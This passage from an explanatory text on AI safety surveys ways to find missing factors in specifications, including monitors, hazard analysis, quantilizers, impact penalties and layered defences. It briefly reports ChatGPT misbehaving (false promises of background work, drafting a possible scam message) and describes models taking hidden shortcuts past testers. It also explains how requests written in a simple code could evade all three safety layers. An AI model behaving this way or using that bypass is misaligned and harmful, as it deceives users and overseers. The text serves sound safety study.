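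Later work made such monitors more practical. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors cannot observe the full state. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues tried verified monitors on ordinary robot hardware. But a monitor checks only the quantities in the model, so it would not detect that the water in the tank had become poisonous if the water level still obeyed the equation.

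### Why a misfit can stay hidden

When a model omits something, its free parameters can take on values that compensate for the omission. In the cup experiment, the researchers repeated the body-avoidance task from a different starting position. Some people's movements happened to avoid the laptop too, so the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. The wrong constants in Varner's blood-clotting model were hard to notice for the same reason.

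The verified car brakes show how dangerous this can be. The model omits the sensor delay, but a permitted friction of 0.58 still explains a stop from 20 metres per second, so a monitor that compares only stopping distances would accept that stop. At 5 metres per second, no permitted friction explains the stopping distance. The monitor would then detect the misfit, but only after the car had hit the obstacle.

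Varied data can reveal such an error sooner. If engineers tested the car at both speeds on an empty track, they would infer friction of 0.58 at the higher speed and 0.38 at the lower one. Friction on the same dry road should not depend on speed that way, so something else must be affecting the distance. Comparing the slopes fitted to the simple machine over different ranges of effort would also have revealed friction.

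Bobu and colleagues describe the problem as fundamental for more flexible models, because some parameter setting can nearly always explain a single demonstration. They propose using many varied demonstrations, since one wrong explanation is unlikely to fit them all. When the demonstrations are few or similar, it is hard to detect that a large neural network is missing something, even though it leaves out less than a model with three features.

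Detection can also fail because the detector doesn't measure what is new about an input. An *anomaly detector* measures how far an input lies from familiar ones, usually by comparing lists of features. Two inputs with identical lists get the same score, however else they differ. The robot in the inverse reward design example could not have flagged lava if its sensors could not distinguish lava from dirt.

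In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue that even successful image anomaly detectors often respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A photograph of an unknown animal alone may get a high anomaly score because nothing in it resembles the training categories. If a familiar dog stands beside the animal, the detector may not flag the image, because it contains familiar features. A self-driving car would have this problem on most streets, where a Onewheel would appear among ordinary cars and pedestrians.

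Lowering the threshold catches more novelty but also causes more false alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is new in a way that matters, and a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Only about one alarm in 106 is real. People who investigate every alarm may stop paying attention and miss the real one.

### Teaching a missing feature

Once a robot detects that its features can't explain a correction, the person who made the correction often knows what is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) lets that person teach the feature directly. To teach a robot arm to keep away from a laptop, the person places its hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels safe, then repeats this from several directions and heights. Each movement is a *feature trace*, a series of positions along which the feature's value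 steadily falls.

The robot trains a small neural network $\phi$ to give every position a value between 0 and 1. The network learns from pairs of positions on the same trace, as a reward model learns from pairs of answers, to score the earlier position higher. A trace with 39 positions contains 741 pairs, so ten such traces provide more than 7,000 comparisons. The network also learns to give the starts of all the traces about the same high value and the ends about the same low one. The robot then adds $\phi$ to its features and returns to the original correction to work out the new feature's weight.

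The usual alternative is to train a network to infer the entire reward from demonstrations of the whole task. A demonstration shows only how the person balances everything at once, and it rarely includes bad positions, whereas the person deliberately starts a trace in one. In three tasks on a real arm, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward than the one learned from demonstrations, at every amount of data tested. When 12 volunteers did the teaching, in a simulator because of the pandemic, the learned features were far better than random ones. Rewards built on these features also beat those learned from an expert's demonstrations.

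This method adds a feature that was missing from the robot's reward, but the person has to supply it. Bobu and colleagues told the volunteers which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether people can identify a missing feature themselves. The researchers also note that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

The network can only build features from the robot's measurements, which here were 27 numbers describing the positions of its joints and nearby objects. If those numbers left out the laptop, teaching the robot in different rooms could not give it a feature for distance from the laptop. Extra measurements also caused a problem, because the network learned accidental correlations between positions and orientations when it was given both. The main results therefore use one or the other.

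*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that start by learning from demonstrations. The person first teaches each feature separately, then shows the robot how to combine them. This helps with features she knows about before training, but not with ones she would think of only after seeing the robot make a mistake.

### Asking about features already on a list

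A robot may have the right feature but learn little about it, because people can't attend to everything at once. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use the variation between demonstrations to infer which features people neglected. A feature stays nearly constant when people control it carefully and varies widely when they neglect it. The robot compares each feature's variance with its variance in simulations where demonstrators either controlled the feature or ignored it. It then names the features that people probably neglected, with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations.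 When it learns from these, it gives more weight to the features it asked about.

In simulation, this generally recovered the reward faster than asking about random features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. Their extra demonstrations raised a normalised score for the learned reward by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when people first watched it perform the task. The benefit depended on the extra weight the robot gave to the named feature. Without that weight, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot named the feature. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

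*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a second paper by the same team, describes a method that requires less from the human teacher. The robot shows two possible movements and asks which is better. Before asking, it divides its features into three groups. It keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Its remaining uncertainty is then mostly about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about those.

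After five questions in simulation, this robot's reward scored 13.0% higher on average than a standard method's, and up to 30.8% higher in some conditions. In a study with 12 people, the division into groups and an explanation of what to look for each improved the result significantly, and using both improved it further. But explanations can be too narrow. In simulations with one neglected feature, the score rose and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

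Both methods sort a list of candidate features instead of discovering new ones. In the first paper, a language model helped by judging whether each listed feature mattered to the task. It correctly dismissed distance from an apple or a fork, but the researchers didn't ask it what was missing from the list. Neither human study tested the diagnosis, because the researchers gave the robot the correct neglected feature. In use, a wrong diagnosis can make the second method discard what the robot has learned about a well-taught feature, or hold a relevant feature's weight near zero.

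### Prompts for hazards nobody has listed

Structured hazard analysis helps people lengthen the list before anything goes wrong. One widely used version is STPA, which Leveson and Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts first state which losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For every control action on the diagram, they consider four ways it could be unsafe:

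- The controller does not give the command when the system needs it.
- The controller gives the command when it causes harm.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Finally, analysts look for causes of each unsafe action. With the verified brakes, they use the prompt "too late" to ask what could delay the command, and the arrow from the sensor to the controller shows them one possible cause, a late report. They don't need to know beforehand that there is a delay or that it lasts 0.3 seconds. Using the second prompt, they find the driver behind, whom the safety property also left out.

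Leveson and Thomas report that STPA, in comparisons on real systems, found every accident scenario that older methods found and many more, often involving software. They advocate the method, and finding more scenarios does not show that the list is complete.

The prompts can reveal factors that nobody had listed, but the analysts still have to imagine the causes, and they can only ask about what is on the diagram. At Tacoma, an engineer who drew the wind as a steady load would have left out the arrow from the deck's movement back to the force of the wind. Before Betley and colleagues published their discovery, few developers would have drawn an arrow from insecure code examples to a model's conversations on other subjects.

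### Failures that users react to

Developers can also search for failures that nobody predicted by studying how people use a model after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it. AI judges, which are not given a list of failures to look for, identify conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, write a diagnosis supported by quotations, and group similar cases together.

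Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet program to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In a third, it ended eight messages in a row by asking permission to continue. Each question was harmless alone, so a test that scored single answers would have missed the pattern.

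As a check, the judges compared three generations of models using only the text of conversations. They found differences that users had already reported, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o. More capable judges also did better on conversations that human experts had labelled.

This method can find kinds of failure that aren't on any list, which neither of Merker and colleagues' methods can do. But it depends on the user's reaction, so it may miss cases where ChatGPT flatters someone into a bad decision and their mood improves. It may also miss harm to other people. In one conversation, ChatGPT wrote a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The judges looked at the conversation only because the message described the sender's distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". The judges must also recognise the behaviour as wrong. And because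 the search begins after release, some users have already been harmed, so the method is unsuitable for discovering catastrophic failures.

### Estimating what remains unseen

However many failures people find, they will want to know how many they have missed. A method from the study of animal species can give a partial answer. Suppose testers run 2,000 independent trials of an AI system and sort the failures into types. Twelve of the types appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing rule* estimates the chance that the next trial will show a type nobody has seen:

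$$\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of trials}} = \frac{12}{2{,}000} = 0.6\%.$$

To see why this works, let $p_i$ be the chance that a trial shows type $i$. The type stays unseen for $n$ trials with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the average chance that the next trial shows something new is

$$\sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n.$$

If each independent trial produces type $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average number of types that appear exactly once in $n$ trials is $\sum_i n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing this by $n$ gives almost the probability that the next trial produces a type not yet seen, which is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. Testers can therefore estimate that probability by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of trials, without knowing any $p_i$ or how many types exist. I. J. Good published this rule in 1953 and credited Alan Turing with the idea.

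Since chance affects the count of 12, the true figure could easily be 0.3% or 1%. The estimate also gives no information about what the unseen types are or how much harm they do. It would fit 60 types that each occur once in 10,000 trials, or 6,000 types that each occur once in a million. Still, it quantifies unrecognised omissions without a long accident record like the one Everett and Dezfuli used for rockets. It can also help testers decide when to stop. Because the discovery rate tends to fall, they can expect at most about six new types in the next 1,000 trials.

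Böhme brought the rule into software testing in *STADS* (2018). In *fuzzing*, a program generates huge numbers of inputs to see whether any crash the software being tested. Böhme treats each input as a sample and, for example, each path through the code as a species. If few paths have appeared only once, the next input is unlikely to take a new path. An input that triggers a new kind of error usually also does something new in the code, so the estimated chance of seeing new behavior is a rough upper limit on the chance of finding a new kind of error, even when testers have found none so far.

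The rule assumes that every trial comes independently from the same distribution. Many modern fuzzers violate this assumption because they keep inputs that reached new code and modify them to reach more. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the standard estimates then substantially understate the risk. As the fuzzer learns, its chance of reaching a particular error rises, but the estimates rely on inputs from earlier in the run, when that chance was lower.

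An attacker can make the error much larger. A failure that occurs once in a million random trials contributes almost nothing to the 0.6%, but an attacker who knows how to cause it can do so on every attempt.

An optimiser can have a similar effect without any intent to cause failures. Suppose the 0.6% is correct for single answers from a language model, and the reward model scores every unseen type of failure above all good answers. If developers generate 512 answers and keep the one with the highest score, the chance that they keep a failure nobody has seen is

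$$1 - 0.994^{512} \approx 95\%.$$

Testers can also lower the estimate by accident. If they repeat each new failure once to confirm it and count the repeats as trials, no type appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero even though the system is as dangerous as before. To avoid this, they would need to count only the original, independent trials. The estimate also depends on how they sort failures into types, since broad categories leave fewer types that appear only once.

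The rule counts only failures that testers recognise. If a model takes shortcuts without mentioning them and the testers read only its reasoning, they will record those trials as successes. Running a million more trials this way would bring the estimated failure rate close to zero without counting any of the shortcuts.

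## Limits that work without naming the missing factor

The methods in the last section try to find what a specification lacks. Other methods limit the damage without identifying the missing factor. Each relies on an assumption instead of a list of harms. One assumption is that ordinary behaviour is safe, and another is that harm will show up as lost options.

### Choosing at random from the better actions

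A system that maximises a flawed proxy reward takes whichever action the proxy rates highest, however strange that action is. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, instead picks at random from the best few per cent of a set of ordinary actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system designed to make money on the stock market, with an objective that ignores whether it causes a crash. Its designers could collect the trades that people make, rank them by expected profit, and have the system pick at random from the top 1%. If people hardly ever make trades that cause crashes, the system will seldom make one either.

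Write $D(a)$ for the probability of action $a$ in the base distribution, and $q$ for the fraction of it that the quantilizer keeps. The quantilizer gives the other actions a probability of zero and scales up the rest until they add up to one. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_D[c]}{q}.$$

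If ordinary actions have an expected cost of one in a million and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most one in ten thousand. The proof assumes only that $c$ is never negative, so the designers don't need to know what $c$ measures.

Best-of-n selection has a similar limit. Among $n$ independent answers, the chance that at least one fails in a particular way is at most $n$ times the chance for a single answer. Keeping the best of 512 answers therefore raises a one-in-a-million chance of failure to about one in 2,000 at most. The divergence penalty used in training against a reward model does not limit how many times likelier a single answer can become. Training a model to act as a quantilizer by itself is still an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter.

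*How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no other method does better against unknown costs. If a method made some action more than $1/q$ times as likely, and that action carried all the cost, the method would break the bound. Among the methods that satisfy the bound, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward. This counts against systems that weigh the proxy reward against resemblance to human behaviour and then take the single best action. With very many possible actions, each has a tiny base probability, so choosing one every time can multiply its expected cost almost without limit.

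### Whether ordinary behaviour is safe

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted base distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate the harm it does. That estimate must not subtract the good it does. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions do hidden harm worth 100 and another 1% do hidden good worth 100. The hidden effects average to zero, but if the proxy ranks the harmful 1% highest, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does harm worth 100 every time. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit and designers know only their average, only plain imitation has any guarantee.

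Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty proxies. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a program that maximised this reward made the robot fall over. On all three tasks, the quantilizers got better true scores than the programs that maximised the proxy. A quantilizer did much better than imitating the human players on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

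Nobody has a formula for what careful people would do, so the base distribution will usually be a model trained to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this weakens the protection, because in an unfamiliar situation a good imitator must give some probability to actions that its demonstrators would never take. Its training data is too limited to rule them out. After training on 10,000 harmless actions, it might reasonably put the chance that the next one is harmful at about 1 in 10,000. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could then do harm 1% of the time, even though the demonstrators never would.

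Cohen and colleagues studied the divergence penalty, not quantilizers. They prove that after a simple event that has never happened before, a system can earn nearly the highest possible reward while staying close to an idealised imitator. More training data tightens the constraint by making the remaining unprecedented events more complex, but it does so extremely slowly. When they trained a language model with this penalty, it exploited the fact that the imitator does not readily rule out simple behaviour. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic. They propose an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, which has good theoretical guarantees but would take too much computation to run exactly. They could not test it.

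Expected harm can also add up over many steps. If a system makes 10,000 choices, each with up to one in ten thousand expected accidents, the bound allows one expected accident in total. The bound is weaker still when harm requires a combination of steps. With $q = 0.01$, each step can become 100 times as likely, so a sequence of three can become a million times as likely, and one that people follow once in a million times could become certain. Designers can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans, which limits the total factor to 100. The system then gains less, because it can only do as well as the best 1% of people's plans.

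Another risk is that a quantilizer might build a maximiser to do its work. MIRI suggests that it would avoid this if such a step is bizarre under the base distribution. But if the base distribution comes from AI engineers, the step would not be bizarre, because they routinely train systems to maximise a reward.

### Penalties for changing the world

An *impact penalty* doesn't need examples of safe behaviour. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, want a robot to walk round a vase instead of through it, although nobody has told it about vases. Their robot maximises

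$$r - \beta\, d(s; s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ measures how far the present state $s$ is from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for an omelette, which requires broken eggs.

Their measure, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of options:

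$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal S} \max\big(R(s';x) - R(s;x),\, 0\big).$$

Here $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states, and in the simplest version $R(s;x)$ is 1 if the robot can get from $s$ to $x$ and 0 if it can't. Suppose the robot can stand in ten places, and the room has two vases, each whole or broken. That makes 40 states. Breaking one vase puts 20 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both puts 30 out of reach, for a penalty of 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had already broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

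*Attainable utility preservation* replaces the states with a set of other goals. It penalises the robot for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal R} \big|V_g(s') - V_g(s)\big|,$$

where $V_g(s)$ is the most the robot could achieve from $s$ if its goal were $g$. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed this in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), and found that it can produce cautious behaviour even when the goals are random. An action with large effects usually changes what the robot could do about many goals, including some that resemble what people want.

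The effect of a side-effect penalty depends heavily on its baseline, the state that outcomes are compared with. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state, the robot took sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating it was irreversible. When they used the state that would have resulted if the robot had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected its reward and then put the vase back to break, since the vase would have broken without it. Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step prevented both problems. But for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash that would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so spilling it would carry no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other bad incentives they have not considered.

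Now suppose the robot's description of the world leaves out the vases. The description has only ten states, one for each place the robot can stand, and the robot can still reach all ten after breaking both vases, so the penalty is zero. Random goals don't help, because the robot can only define goals in terms of what it represents. If broken pieces blocked one of the ten places, the penalty would be 0.1, reflecting some of the damage.

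An impact penalty can therefore protect something whose value the designers left out, as long as the robot represents the thing. The household robot clearing out the shed had no concept of sentimental value, but if it represented the letters as objects, a penalty would discourage it from burning them, since it could never get them back.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an ideal case in which a robot keeps constant every attribute that its proxy omits. If the proxy values the other attributes as people do, every gain in the proxy is then a real gain. In the recommendation example, all four attributes started at 4, and a system whose proxy counted only revenue and engagement lowered total utility from 16 to 14.1. If it had to keep diversity and well-being at 4, it could raise the other two to 5.8 each, and total utility would rise to 19.7, close to the maximum of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell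 point out, however, that it is hard to make a robot leave a large, unknown set of attributes alone.

Exact relative reachability also takes too much computation to use outside very small simulated worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds that existing impact measures require the system to observe the state of its environment, which advanced agents often can't do fully. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises attainable utility preservation to other ways of scoring actions. Its method adjusts the penalty's strength while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a violation.

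### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Bengio and colleagues' cautious system blocks actions that are dangerous under a plausible theory, but its guarantee holds only if the true theory is on its list. This assumption is called *realizability*, and *Embedded Agency* explains that Bayesian estimates are hard to trust without it. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a mathematical theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, weakens the assumption by allowing a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is the set $H$ of all environments that fit the part it describes, whatever happens in the rest.

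Suppose an agent watches a long string of zeros and ones. Before each digit, it can pass or bet 1 unit on what comes next. Every second digit is 0, and the others follow a rule too complicated for the agent to represent. An ordinary Bayesian agent considers only complete rules for the whole string, and all of them are wrong. It may learn to predict every second digit but also become confident about the others. If it always loses its bets on those others, the losses cancel out its winnings.

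The infra-Bayesian agent can consider the hypothesis "every second digit is 0, and the rest could be anything". It judges a plan by the worst environment the hypothesis allows, so it bets on every second digit and doesn't bet on the others. This earns 0.5 units a digit on average, whatever the complicated rule is.

With several partial hypotheses $H_1, H_2, \dots$, the agent gives each a weight $w_i$ and chooses the plan $\pi$ that solves

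$$\max_\pi \sum_i w_i \min_{e \in H_i} \mathbb{E}_e[u(\pi)].$$

It averages over the hypotheses, as a Bayesian would, but assumes the worst within each one. Kosoy and Appel also give a rule for updating on evidence. This rule keeps the agent's later choices consistent with its original plan, which simpler forms of worst-case reasoning often fail to do.

The theory's main guarantee applies to *learnable* families of hypotheses, roughly those in which the agent can find out what it needs to know without making a mistake it can't recover from. If one of the hypotheses is true of the part it describes, a patient enough agent eventually does about as well as the best plan for the worst case under that hypothesis. In the betting example, that means at least about 0.5 units per digit.

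This allows for phenomena that nobody has thought of, but the guarantee may be too weak to be useful. At Tacoma, a hypothesis that specified the steel but not the wind's forces would have allowed for flutter. It would also have allowed for forces strong enough to destroy any bridge, so every design would fall in the worst case and the engineers could not choose between them. To get a useful answer, they would have had to limit the forces, and that limit might have excluded flutter. The agent also takes its utility $u$ as given, so if $u$ leaves out something people value, the theory doesn't supply it.

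So far, infra-Bayesianism's guarantees apply to idealised agents or simple learning problems, and no one knows how to carry out the worst-case calculation for an agent as complex as a large language model.

### Margins, stages and layers

Engineers have long protected against causes of failure they can't list. A bridge's margin of strength, for example, covers rust as well as weak steel. Developers of AI systems can do the same by limiting something that many kinds of harm depend on. If an agent that buys office supplies can spend only $500, a misread order, a fraudulent seller and an error nobody has thought of can each waste at most $500. The limit doesn't stop the agent from sending the company's customer list to the seller, because that costs no money.

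A broader limit restricts more kinds of harm but also makes the system less useful. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in their model, limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Cross and colleagues likewise favour limiting optimisation over relying on training alone. In practice, developers would have to find the right limit without knowing what they are guarding against.

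Gradual release relies on people noticing harm while it is still small. Suppose an unlisted fault harms one user in 10,000. If a developer releases the system to a million people at once, the fault harms about 100 of them. If the developer starts with 10,000 users, the fault harms one person on average, and there is a 63% chance that at least one case occurs before the wider release. A second stage with 100,000 users would almost certainly produce several cases.

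Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical version of this argument. If a robot can waste resources freely, no proxy is safe for any length of time, and the only guaranteed protection is to switch the robot off at once. But if it reduces one attribute only when this increases another, and changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people respond, people can keep replacing its proxy with what they currently care about most. They prove that each step then leaves people better off, until further trades between the most important attributes bring no gain. The proof assumes that people can see the whole state of the world and know how much they value each attribute, so it covers attributes missing from the proxy but not ones that people have overlooked.

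A small release also doesn't reveal harm that appears only at scale. A thousand copies of a trading program might sell the same shares without moving the price, while a million copies could start a crash. And some harm is irreversible even at a small scale. Once a model has given someone instructions for making a weapon, the developer can't take them back, even by withdrawing the model within minutes.

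Developers can also use several layers of defence, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, adds a filter that checks its answers, and has a second model review each conversation. Suppose also that each layer misses 1% of dangerous requests. If the misses are independent, all three layers fail on one in a million dangerous requests.

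The company trained all three layers on examples in plain language. Suppose one dangerous request in 1,000 is written in a simple code that the chatbot can read, and the chatbot also answers in code. No layer recognises these conversations as dangerous.

| Change to the defences | Dangerous requests that get through |
|---|---|
| Three layers, as the company calculated | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Three layers, with the coded requests | 1 in 1,000 |
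| Each layer misses a tenth as many plain requests | 1 in 1,000 |
| A fourth layer trained on the same examples | 1 in 1,000 |
| A fourth layer that doesn't depend on language | 1 in 100,000 |

Testing each layer separately would still show a miss rate of 1%, because the coded requests account for only a tenth of its misses. The company's miss rates are right, but its calculation omits a cause of misses that the layers share, just as the reactor's analysts omitted the flood that submerged both generators. Running the same requests through all three layers would reveal the problem only if some of them were in code.

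The last row of the table assumes a different kind of layer, such as a supplier that checks who is ordering dangerous materials and misses one buyer in 100. This layer can catch someone who used the code, even though the supplier has never heard of the code. The company would need this layer most if the code became widely known, because attackers could then use it for every request and the first three layers would stop nothing.
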